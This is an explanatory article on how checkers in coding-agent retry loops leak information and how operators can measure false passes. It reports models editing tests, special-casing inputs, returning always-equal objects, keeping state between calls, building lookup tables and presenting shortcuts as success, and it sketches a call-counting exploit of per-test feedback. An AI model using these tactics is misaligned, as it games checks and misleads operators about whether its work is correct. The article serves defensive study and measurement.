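# Limiting what checkers reveal to AI agents in retry loops

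## How a retry loop works and what its checker gives away

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for one such agent, describes three phases that blend together, which are gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When a user asks it to fix failing tests, the agent might run them, read the errors, find and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. It can open any file in the project directory and run any command its user could type, so it can also read and rewrite the tests unless someone prevents this.

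A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A collection of tests is called a test suite. Suites matter more when agents write the code, because an agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a comparison of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the problem in only 44% of them. The operator therefore uses a checker, a program that accepts or rejects the agent's work. The checker is usually a test suite, but it can also be a proof checker, which verifies a formal mathematical proof, or a second model acting as judge.

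In a retry loop, an agent submits work, a checker tests it, and if the work is rejected, the agent receives a failure message and tries again. The loop ends when the checker accepts the work or the attempts run out. The failure message is everything the checker returns after a rejection. Retry loops are now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command, `/goal`, that sends the agent back to work each time it tries to stop, until it meets the user's condition or reaches a cap such as five tries. The guide recommends using the number of tests passed as a condition. Research systems use stricter versions. In *ExecCritic* (2026), which repairs bugs, the agent never sees the test file, the loop ends at the first valid pass, and the controller submits the fifth revision even if it fails.

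Each failure message helps the agent find real faults. It may also help the agent reach a false pass, where the checker accepts work that does not do what the task asked.

### One function, two runs

Suppose the task is to write `is_leap(year)`, which should return True for leap years in the Gregorian calendar. A year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that century years count only if 400 divides them. The checker tries 2023, 2024, 1900, 2000 and 2100 in that order, stops at the first failure, and returns the input, the expected value and the value it got. (In the code below, `%` gives the remainder after division.)

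| Attempt | First run: the code | Checker's reply | Second run: the code | Checker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `year % 4 == 0` | 1900: expected False, got True | `year % 4 == 0` | 1900: expected False, got True |
| 2 | adds `and year % 100 != 0` | 2000: expected True, got False | adds `if year == 1900: return False` | 2100: expected False, got True |
| 3 | adds `or year % 400 == 0` | accepted | changes the added line to `if year in (1900, 2100): return False` | accepted |

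In the first run, the agent took 1900 as a hint about century years and looked for the rule. In the second, it copied the expected value into the code. Programmers call this special-casing, which means writing code that recognises particular test inputs and returns the answers the tests expect. The second function is wrong for 1800, 2200 and most other century years, but the checker accepted both functions. The first failure message was identical in both runs.

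### The three things a checker gives the agent

The leap-year checker handed over two things at once, and a real one often hands over a third.

The tests' content is their inputs and expected values. An agent gets it by opening the test files or, as described above, piece by piece through failure messages. The results are whether the agent's attempt passed, how many tests failed, and which ones. The third is the power to change the evaluation code, which covers the tests, their configuration and data, and the scripts that run them and compute the verdict.

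An operator can grant these separately. The *ExecCritic* agent sees the results but not the test file. An agent with read-only tests sees both the content and the results but cannot change the verdict. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses perhaps the smallest setting that grants all three. The model may write to two files, one containing an arithmetic puzzle with a blank for the answer and the other containing the function that checks it.

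Most of the available measures act on one of the three. Hidden tests keep their content from the agent, though it may still learn some of their results. Regenerated tests, which the operator creates anew for each attempt, expose content that is useless on the next attempt. Shorter failure messages reduce the results the agent sees and any content included with them, and a limit on retries reduces how many results it collects. Protecting the test files or inspecting the diff (the line-by-line record of what the agent changed) addresses only the power to alter evaluation code. Operators can also monitor the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misused what it has, but this removes none of the three.

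Agents can also find answers that no checker gave them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed the runs of one of its own coding models during training. The model searched the project's version history in 21% of the runs and retrieved existing solutions in 4%. Closing these channels requires cleaning the history and restricting network access, regardless of what the failure messages contain.

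### Four routes to a false pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents impossible tasks, whose tests contradict the written specification so that any pass is a false pass. From the transcripts they identified four routes:

- Editing tests: the agent changes or deletes the test that fails.
- Special-casing: the code detects the test's input and returns the answer the test expects.
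- Overriding comparison: the code returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- Keeping state between calls: the code remembers earlier calls and answers the same input differently the next time.

The examples are more inventive than the definitions suggest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion in a faulty test from a machine-learning library and added a comment about how Python treats classes. GPT-5 had to make one error code equal two different strings, so it wrapped the error code in a class that equals any string. In a database test that required two different outputs for the same input, Sonnet 3.7 added a counter and returned a different database name on the second call.

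Only the first route modifies the test files, so an agent can take any of the other three while obeying an instruction not to modify the tests, and making the files read-only doesn't block those routes. The routes also require different information. Special-casing depends on inputs and expected answers, so withholding these should hinder it most. Shorter failure messages are a poor defence against an object that equals everything, because the agent needs to know only that the test makes a comparison, not what answer it expects.

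The route an operator should worry about most depends on the model. On tasks with contradictory tests drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four routes in more than 14% of their false passes, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. These models are from 2025, and the proportions will have changed since.

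The list is not complete. In *Countdown-Code*, the model can instead rewrite the puzzle by changing the target number to one it can reach. After training, one small Qwen model did this in all of its false passes. A larger one, which had first learned from examples that included some cheating, rewrote the checking function in nearly all of its false passes.

### Exploiting the tests and merely fitting them

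In a third run of the leap-year task, the agent only partly remembers the rule and writes that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 1000. The function passes all five tests but is wrong for 1600 and 2400. The code overfits the tests, much as a statistical model can fit its data too closely, even though the agent copied nothing and did not try to cheat.

The Qwen Team makes much the same distinction between false passes that arise passively, because the tests have gaps, and those that arise because the agent actively exploits information leaked to it. The literature usually calls the second kind reward hacking, though many authors use the term for both.

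*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports clear cases of both deliberate exploits and unintended failures. One agent, asked for a C compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs (those the agent could run while it worked) and returned their stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Agents asked for a database often wrote a separate handler for each command of the query language SQL. One such system passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its handlers failed when a query combined commands. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this second failure as deliberate. In their classification, deliberate exploits are rare and failures to combine features are common.

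Many solutions are hard to classify as either honest attempts or cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) has a separate category for "heuristic solutions", such as code that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced these on 20.7% of 145 well-posed problems and hard-coded test answers on 2.1%. A programmer who had run out of ideas might submit the same kind of code as a best effort. Reading the agent's explanation does not always make its intent clear. Claude Opus 4.1, told to replace outdated setting names in a database module, kept giving the old names priority, as the faulty test required, and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

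Agents that take a shortcut often show in writing that they recognize a problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two judge models labelled 681 runs as reward hacking. In 59.3% of them, the agent's own prose identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 42.7%, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. These figures are rough, because a third model sorted the runs and an agent's prose is an imperfect record of what drove its choice.

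The distinction matters when choosing a measure. A monitor that looks for admissions or suspicious edits can catch the lookup table but not the misremembered leap-year rule. A test for the year 2400 catches the misremembered rule, and a test for 2200 catches the copied values, whatever the agent intended.

### Why the loop keeps whatever passes

A retry loop that stops at the first pass accepts whatever the checker passes, including false passes. Suppose each attempt at a task is a genuine pass with probability *g* and a false pass with probability *f*, and the checker rejects the rest. The loop then ends in a false pass with probability *f*/(*f* + *g*), however many attempts it takes, so retrying on any single task does not make an accepted solution less trustworthy.

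Across a mixture of tasks, the share of accepted solutions that are false passes rises with retries. Take 100 easy tasks with *g* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.02, and 100 hard ones with *g* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.04. After one attempt each, the checker has accepted about 68 solutions, of which 6 are false passes, or 9%. After up to ten attempts, it has accepted about 146, of which 34 are false passes, or 23%. Most easy tasks are accepted early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a false pass is more likely than a real solution. Of the solutions accepted on the second attempt or later, 36% are false passes. An operator who records only the final pass loses a useful warning sign, the number of rejections before it.

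Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this pattern on short Python problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then graded them on a much larger set. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, more steeply for some models than others. The faults they looked at were mostly honest mistakes, such as a function that turned decimals into whole numbers and another that failed on an empty list. Weaker models had a larger share of false passes among their accepted solutions, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since replicated this link between a model's accuracy and its false passes on three benchmarks.

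Those attempts were independent, with no failure message between them. In a retry loop, *f* can change because the agent learns from each rejection that its last approach failed. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their score after each attempt, asked them to reflect, and stopped at the first success. In one task, success required doctoring a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate single attempts, but did it in 2% of its retry runs, and the rate for stronger models of the time rose from near zero to as much as 97%. The task had no honest route to a high score, so the result shows how readily an agent in a loop finds a trick, but not how often it would choose the trick over an honest solution within reach.

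A loop that keeps the highest-scoring attempt, instead of stopping at the first one that passes, has the same problem. The search that produced the lookup-table compiler had earlier produced a genuine compiler, 7,900 lines long, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search dropped it because the lookup-table compiler passed 97% of the visible tests.

### The same detail serves repair and false passes

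Most parts of a failure message that help an agent repair its code can also help it get a false pass. One agent used "1900: expected False, got True" to work out the century rule, while another pasted the expected value into its code.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which the agent can change only its own program and sees one failing test per attempt. They deliberately made some of the tests wrong. In one example, the model's first program was correct, but the checker returned a wrong test that the program had failed. The model rewrote the program to satisfy that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. An agent that trusts failure messages will fix real faults quickly, but it will also break a correct program to satisfy a wrong test. *ExecCritic* tries to counter this by warning its agent that a generated test may be incomplete, over-specific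 or wrong.

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and raised the average false-pass rate on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%. One increase cannot simply be subtracted from the other, because the five points apply only where a test contradicts the specification, which should be uncommon in a well-kept project, and some of the three points may also be false passes. Hiding the tests altogether brought false passes on the impossible tasks close to zero, but it also lowered the pass rate on the ordinary ones.

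Trimming the message is also difficult. If the leap-year message omits the expected value and says only "failed on 1900", the agent can still infer the answer, because the function returns either True or False and one of them was wrong. For a function that returns a long string, omitting the expected value would remove nearly everything worth copying. If the message says only "a test failed", an agent that knows the calendar can still work out the century rule. But if the rule were a company's private definition of a billing year, missing from the specification and visible only in the tests, the agent would have no honest way to find it.

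## Measuring false passes and lost solutions

Withholding information from an agent may prevent false passes, but it may also lose genuine solutions. Both effects lower the checker's pass rate, so the pass rate alone cannot distinguish them. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran several models on the same bug-fixing tasks under a standard harness (the software that runs the agent and its tests) and a strict one. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% under the standard harness to 82.0% under the strict one. Cursor attributes such drops to reward hacking, including the use of known fixes. But a copied fix may well repair the bug, so the drop of about nine points does not necessarily represent nine false passes per 100 tasks.

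An operator needs two numbers, genuine solutions and false passes per 100 tasks, with the measure and without it. Four steps produce them:

1. Run a fixed set of ordinary tasks through the loop both ways, keeping the model, the instructions and the limit on attempts the same.
2. Run a set of impossible tasks both ways and count the passes.
3. Score the results of the ordinary tasks again, on tests the agent never touched.
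4. Read a sample of the work by hand, including some that the checker rejected.

For the third step, the tests must be inaccessible to the agent. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has one scorer that the agent can read and sometimes edit, and a second in an isolated container that recomputes the result on separate data. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) copies the agent's files only after the agent's container has stopped, so the agent cannot alter the copy. The operator must also keep the scores from these tests out of the failure messages, or the agent will start fitting its work to them.

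### How ImpossibleBench makes a task impossible

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from SWE-bench and from the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A one-off task changes a single expected value, so a test of the leap-year function might require 2024 to return False. An agent can pass it by adding one special case to the code. A conflicting task keeps the original assertion and adds another with the same input and a different answer, so 2024 has to return both True and False. To pass, the agent has to edit the tests, keep state between calls or interfere with the comparison.

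Agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions, with feedback after each. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the specification.

Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running each one against the project's real fix and against the unrepaired code, since a valid altered test fails on both. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, which left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench came without standard solutions, so its 103 tasks per version were not checked this way.

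This check misses alterations that break the test file altogether, because a broken file fails both runs and so looks valid. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered file would not compile, crashed on loading or lacked a file it needed. An agent that leaves the tests alone has almost no way to pass such a task, so including these tasks lowers the measured rate.

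A few of the conflicting requirements may also be possible to meet. One task, from the astronomy library Astropy, requires the same error message to match both "random_attr" and "prop". The matching function searches for the text anywhere in the message, so a message that mentions both names would pass, and it is debatable whether that violates the bug report. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, most of the rare passes seemed to come from code written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. It is worth reading the passes on impossible tasks before counting them as misconduct.

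Operators can make impossible tasks from their own projects by taking tasks with a known good solution and changing one expected value in each task's tests. They then need to check that the good solution fails the changed assertion and no other, which catches broken test files and changes that had no effect. The set should include easy tasks, because Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original was easy.

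### What the rates look like

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The setups also differed, with a full set of tools for the SWE-bench agents and a bare submission loop for the LiveCodeBench runs.

Results for 2026 models vary just as widely. Ghosh tested three Claude models on LiveCodeBench tasks, allowing them tools and three submissions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task, and every false pass relied on a special case. Sonnet, the mid-sized model, had by far the highest rate of false passes, so a model's size or price is a poor guide to that rate.

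Developers sometimes report similar tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and safety. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The figures for the older Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

Small details of the set-up can matter more than the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that the model gpt-5.6-luna, working alone, cheated on 7% of problems with a faulty test. When told in one added sentence that work passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without that sentence, agents with access to a team record that was still empty cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence accurately describes how a retry loop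 works, and many operators will have written something like it into their instructions, so they should measure with the exact prompt they use.

Further training can also change a model's false-pass rate. After Khursheed and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded exploits, its false-pass rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. A rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be a poor estimate for a newer version.

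### From impossible tasks to real ones

All these rates apply only to impossible tasks. If 5% of an operator's real tasks had tests that contradicted the specification, a 54% rate would produce about 2.7 false passes per 100 tasks (0.05 × 0.54 × 100). If only 1% had such tests, it would produce about 0.5 per 100.

The share of broken tests therefore matters as much as the agent's behaviour, but few operators will know it. They can estimate it by running known good solutions against the tests, or by reading the tasks that agents keep failing. The share is unlikely to be zero. In the ordinary tasks that Ghosh used as a control, at least one visible test contradicted the documentation of the function it tested.

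Impossible tasks are also a poor measure of false passes on tasks that the agent could have solved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers this case by offering shortcuts alongside honest solutions. The Countdown puzzles are convenient here because a second program can check the arithmetic exactly. Khalifa and colleagues collected 15,599 passing runs by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% were false passes, some of which came after the model had failed to find a solution.

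Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a much lower figure from training. On a large family of coding environments, the model was rewarded for fetching answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, with Anthropic's classifier flagging 20% to 28% of each model's episodes on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models. The classifier looks for stolen answers, so all these figures may miss agents that special-case a visible test.

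The operator estimates total false passes by adding those on impossible tasks to those on solvable ones. If a share *p* of tasks is impossible, and the agent falsely passes a share *r* of the impossible tasks and a share *s* of the solvable ones, the total per 100 tasks is 100 × (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*). The second step of the procedure gives *r*, and the third and fourth steps give *s*.

### What the visible-hidden gap can and cannot show

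The visible-hidden gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests of the same requirements. If an agent's programs pass 95% of the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. *SpecBench*, the source of the lookup-table compiler, uses this gap as its main measure.

A gap between the visible and hidden pass rates can arise without any exploitation. Suppose half of an agent's honest attempts are correct, and a fifth contain a slip that only the hidden tests catch. If the loop retries until the visible tests pass, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, of the accepted solutions will fail a hidden test. The visible pass rate will be close to 100%, and the gap will be close to 29 points.

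The hidden tests may also be harder than the visible ones, stricter than the specification, or wrong. Running known good solutions on both sets will expose some of these faults, since a correct program should show no gap. If a gap remains because the hidden tests are harder, the operator can still compare the gap with and without the measure, using the same two test sets each time.

A gap of zero between visible and hidden test results doesn't rule out exploitation either. An object that counts as equal to everything passes both the hidden and the visible tests. False passes also go undetected when both sets of tests omit the same requirement, which is likely if one person or model wrote them together.

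### Reading a sample by hand

Reading helps most with solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, because the reader can tell whether the code special-cases the visible tests, contains an ordinary mistake, or failed because the hidden test is faulty. A random sample of solutions that passed both sets should come next, since any faults in them have escaped automatic scoring. The reader should also look at some rejected solutions, because the checker may have turned down correct programs, and neither set of test results would show that loss.

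A sample with no false passes gives only a loose upper limit on the false-pass rate. If a reader finds none among *n* randomly chosen solutions, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which is 5% for 60 solutions and 1% for 300.

Software can help choose what else to read. *Hodoscope* (2026) groups similar agent actions and shows which groups are more common under one condition than another. It compared about 7,000 of GPT-5's actions on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with about 26,000 on impossible ones. Groups of edited assertions, special-case code and stored state appeared only on the impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues had needed to read whole transcripts to find the same patterns. An operator could use the same method to compare runs before and after a new measure and see whether the agent has switched to a different route.

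### When a measure pays for itself

Let *v* be the value of a genuine solution and *c* the cost of a false pass, each compared with a plain rejection that sends the task to a person. Suppose that the loop produces *G* genuine solutions and *F* false passes per 100 tasks without the measure, and *G′* and *F′* with it. The loop is then worth *vG* − *cF* without the measure and *vG′* − *cF′* with it. The second amount is larger when *c*(*F* − *F′*) > *v*(*G* − *G′*). If the measure does prevent some false passes, dividing both sides gives the break-even rule:

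*c* / *v* > (*G* − *G′*) / (*F* − *F′*)

The measure is worthwhile when the harm from one false pass exceeds the total value of the genuine solutions lost, on average, to prevent it.

In an invented example, 100 tasks yield 83 genuine solutions and 5 false passes without the measure, and 76 genuine solutions and 1 false pass with it. The measure loses 7 genuine solutions and prevents 4 false passes, so the threshold is 7/4 = 1.75. If a false pass does as much harm as a genuine solution does good, the measure lowers the loop's net value from 78 to 75. If it does three times as much harm, the measure raises the net value from 68 to 73. The measure could therefore be worth using on code that moves money but not on scripts that someone reads before running. If the measure has running costs, the operator adds them to the value of the lost solutions.

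The rule also works in reverse for a feature that adds both genuine and false passes, such as the extra submissions that raised the pass rate by three percentage points on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and five on conflicting ones. Assume that 5% of real tasks are impossible and that all the extra passes on ordinary tasks are genuine. Per 100 tasks, the extra submissions then add 2.85 genuine solutions and 0.25 false passes, so they are worth having unless the harm from a false pass is more than about 11 times the benefit of a genuine solution. If one of the three extra points on ordinary tasks consists of false passes, that limit drops to about 1.6 times. The result depends mostly on how many of the extra passes on ordinary tasks are genuine, which only the third and fourth steps can determine.

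### How many tasks the comparison needs

Detecting a difference of a few points takes more tasks than most people would guess. The table gives the approximate number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. The middle column assumes that the runs with and without the measure use different tasks, and the last column assumes that they use the same tasks.

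| Change to detect | Different tasks, number per condition | Same tasks both times |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions fall from 83% to 76% | 520 | 175, if 9% of tasks are lost and 2% gained |
| False passes on ordinary tasks fall from 5% to 1% | 280 | 200, if no new ones appear |
| Passes on impossible tasks fall from 54% to 30% | 65 | 40, if 28% stop and 4% start |
| Passes on impossible tasks rise from 33% to 38% | 1,430 | 470, if 10% start and 5% stop |

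The middle column comes from a standard formula. If the two rates are *a* and *b*, each condition needs about 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)² tasks. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Using the same tasks both times takes fewer runs because some tasks are easy or hard whatever the operator does, and these drop out of the comparison. An exact McNemar test counts only the tasks whose result changed. After Ghosh added one sentence to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5's false passes fell from 22 to 8 on the same 60 impossible tasks. Fifteen tasks stopped producing a false pass and one started. If the sentence had made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments.

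Sixty tasks were enough to detect the effect because it was so large. For a later experiment of the same size, Ghosh calculated a 95% chance of detecting a return to the original rate of cheating, but only a 41% chance of detecting a rise half that size. The check for lost solutions was even weaker, with only 30 ordinary tasks, of which the model passed 28 or 29 under each wording. Ghosh acknowledges that this rules out only large losses. The seven-point loss in the invented example would be about two tasks out of 30.

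This imbalance will be common, because false passes on impossible tasks are frequent and easy to count, while a loss of genuine solutions is small and takes many runs to detect. An operator who runs equal numbers of impossible and ordinary tasks will tend to see that a measure reduces false passes but miss the genuine solutions it loses. Most runs should therefore be on ordinary tasks.

Even a large experiment leaves the break-even threshold uncertain. With 1,000 different tasks in each condition, the invented example would give 95% intervals of roughly 3.5 to 10.5 genuine solutions lost and 2.5 to 5.5 false passes prevented per 100 tasks. Combining the extremes of these intervals puts the threshold between about 0.6 and 4. An operator who thinks a false pass does ten times as much harm as a genuine solution does good can adopt the measure with some confidence, but one who puts the ratio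 at 2 cannot yet tell whether the measure is worthwhile.

Agents' results also vary when nothing has changed. When Ghosh repeated the original condition on 20 of the impossible tasks, false passes rose from 6 to 10. That difference could be chance, but an operator who had introduced a new measure between the runs might have blamed the measure. Operators can estimate how much difference to expect from chance by running the unchanged loop a second time, alongside the altered one.

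## How much each kind of failure message gives away

A test runner, the program that runs tests and prints the results, can reveal more in a failure message than the operator intended. When a comparison fails, pytest, a common runner for Python, prints both sides, as in `assert 3 == 4`. If the operator adds an explanation to the test, pytest prints it but still prints both values.

Programming contests reveal much less to entrants. Kattis' *How judging is done* describes a judge that stops at the first error and reports its type, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit. ORAC, a training site, gives a verdict on every test but shows only the sample tests.

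The table shows the range of failure messages for one fault. The task is to write `to_seconds`, which converts a duration such as "2h" into seconds. The agent's version ignores everything after the first unit and fails 3 of the checker's 60 tests.

| Level of detail | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Rejected |
| Number passed | 57 of 60 tests passed |
| Pass or fail for each test | Tests 12, 31 and 44 failed, all others passed |
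| Test name or category | `test_mixed_units` failed |
| Error type and location | AssertionError in `test_durations.py`, line 48 |
| Failing input | Failed on "1h30m" |
| Input with expected value | "1h30m": expected 5400, got 3600 |
| Full test source | `assert to_seconds("1h30m") == 5400`, with any set-up code around it |

The order is only rough. The name `test_mixed_units` points to a requirement, but a programmer could have named the same test `test_1h30m_is_5400`, which gives away the answer. The error type adds little when the program returns a wrong value, because nearly every such failure in Python is an AssertionError. A crash such as `KeyError: 'm'` is more useful because it points to a fault in the agent's own code, but it also reveals part of the input.

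### A worst-case bound on false passes

An operator can calculate an upper limit on the damage by counting the different programs that the messages could lead an agent to submit. This assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the program will receive, that the operator fixed them before the loop began, and that the agent learns about them only through failure messages. A program counts as faulty if it fails on at least 5% of inputs.

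A single faulty program written without any knowledge of the tests passes each test with probability at most 0.95, so it passes 60 of them with probability at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

Now suppose the agent gets ten attempts and the checker returns only "accepted" or "rejected". An acceptance ends the loop, so an agent making its fourth attempt must have read "rejected" three times. It could therefore have written its fourth program before the loop began, and the same is true of the other nine. (If the model makes random choices, imagine that it made them all beforehand.) At most ten programs are involved, so the chance that the checker accepts a faulty program is at most 10 × 0.95^*n* for *n* tests. About 105 tests bring this back to 4.6%.

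If the checker also reports the number of tests passed, a rejected program can score anything from 0 to *n* − 1. The agent may have a different second program ready for each of those *n* scores, a different third program for each of the *n*² pairs of scores, and so on up to *n*^9 possible tenth programs. The possible programs for earlier attempts add almost nothing to that total. The operator now needs *n*^9 × 0.95^*n* to be no more than 4.6%, which takes about 1,320 tests.

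If the checker reports pass or fail for each of *n* tests, the first rejection alone can take 2^*n* − 1 forms. Multiplying 2^*n* by 0.95^*n* gives 1.9^*n*, which is above 1 and grows with every test. Each doubling of the number of possible programs requires about 13.5 more tests, but each added test doubles the number of possible replies, so the operator can never add enough tests.

The same sum works for any reply that comes from a fixed list. These figures are for ten attempts:

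| Reply to a rejected attempt | Programs the agent might submit | Tests needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| "Rejected" | 10 | 105 |
| One of five error types | 2.4 million | 350 |
| One of ten named requirements | 1.1 billion | 470 |
| Exact number passed | 10^28 | 1,320 |
| Pass or fail for each test | more than 2^*n* | no number is enough |

An agent could exploit the leak shown in the last row. Suppose a checker runs all its leap-year tests in one process and always in the same order. The agent first submits a function that always returns True, and the list of passes and failures reveals the right answer to every test. It then submits a function that counts its calls and returns those answers in order, which passes the whole suite, however large. Kattis restarts the program for each test, so a function can't count calls in memory.

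Messages that quote a test need a slightly different argument, because the number of possible quotations has no useful limit. Suppose the checker shows the full source of one failing test per rejection. After nine rejections the agent knows nine tests, but its tenth program must still pass all the tests it hasn't seen. Counting the ways of choosing those nine tests gives a requirement of about 1,330, barely more than when the checker reports the number of tests passed.

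When each message shows one failing test, a small suite is easier to special-case than a large one. A program that fails 5% of inputs will fail about 3 of 60 tests, so three messages are enough to special-case them all. It would fail more than 60 of 1,330 tests, and ten attempts would be far too few. But a checker that returned every failing test at once would give away all the answers in its first message. By this measure, showing one failing test in full is much safer than reporting briefly on all of them.

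### Why the bound is not a forecast

The bound covers the worst possible agent, one that uses the message "57 of 60" as a code for choosing its next program rather than as a reason to go back to the specification. It limits the chance that a loop accepts a faulty program at all, not the share of accepted programs that are faulty.

The bound's assumptions also don't fit most test suites, which people write by hand. The leap-year function `year % 4 == 0` is wrong in only 3 years out of 400, so the bound does not count it as faulty, and it would pass 105 randomly chosen years about 45% of the time. A single hand-picked test for 1900 catches it. Well-chosen tests can do far better than random ones, but no formula gives the size of the difference.

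Experiments with language models have produced mixed results. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw the exact validation score of each model they submitted, while others learned only whether it beat the best so far. Even with exact scores, results on validation data and unseen data stayed close. The agents with one bit of feedback did at least as well on unseen data as those with exact scores on all eight datasets. Serious overfitting appeared only when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

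Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found more problems without any such instruction. Three models wrote programs for graphics processors and, after each round, saw their program's speed and correctness on every measured configuration. Of 53 improvements, 16 failed to carry over to an unmeasured configuration. In nine of the 16, the model had tuned its program to the measured cases at the expense of others. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast path for polynomials of degree 2 and called that degree "the benchmark case". The program became about eight times faster on the measured configurations and 10% slower than the original on degree 3.

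Gallego also calculated a similar bound for these runs. To certify the final score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds, the checker would need about 530 configurations if it returned one bit per round, and about 67,000 if it returned exact speeds for three configurations. It had only three configurations, so the bound guaranteed nothing for these runs. Most of the improvements were still genuine, so a loop can usually work even without such a guarantee.

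### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Statisticians faced this problem before coding agents existed. An analyst sets aside some data, called a holdout, to check conclusions drawn from the rest. If the analyst checks against the holdout repeatedly and adjusts the analysis each time, the conclusions start to fit the holdout too.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on pure noise. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the holdout, and combined them into one predictor. Its measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%.

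Their paper gives the general form of the bound above. If a bad outcome has probability at most *β* for each fixed reply, and there are *N* possible replies, then its probability after the analyst has seen a reply is at most *Nβ*. In the retry loop, *β* is 0.95^*n* and the possible replies are the possible histories of the loop. The bound does not depend on how clever the agent is. *VERSE* (2026) applies the argument to a program that tunes the software around an agent, and notes that the size and content of what the program writes do not affect the bound either.

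Dwork and colleagues also proposed Thresholdout, a method for consulting a holdout many times. In a retry loop, the checker would compare the pass rates on visible and hidden tests. If they roughly agree, it returns the visible rate, which the agent already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden rate with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The agent can ask a very large number of questions as long as it seldom overfits. In the experiment on noise, the method kept the reported accuracy close to the truth, but the holdout had 10,000 examples, and few test suites are that large.

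The Ladder suits a loop better because it tracks only the best result so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and watch a public ranking. Let *L* be the error rate of the new submission on the hidden data, *R* the error rate last published, and *η* a chosen step:

- If *L* < *R* − *η*, publish *L*, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
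- Otherwise, publish *R* again.

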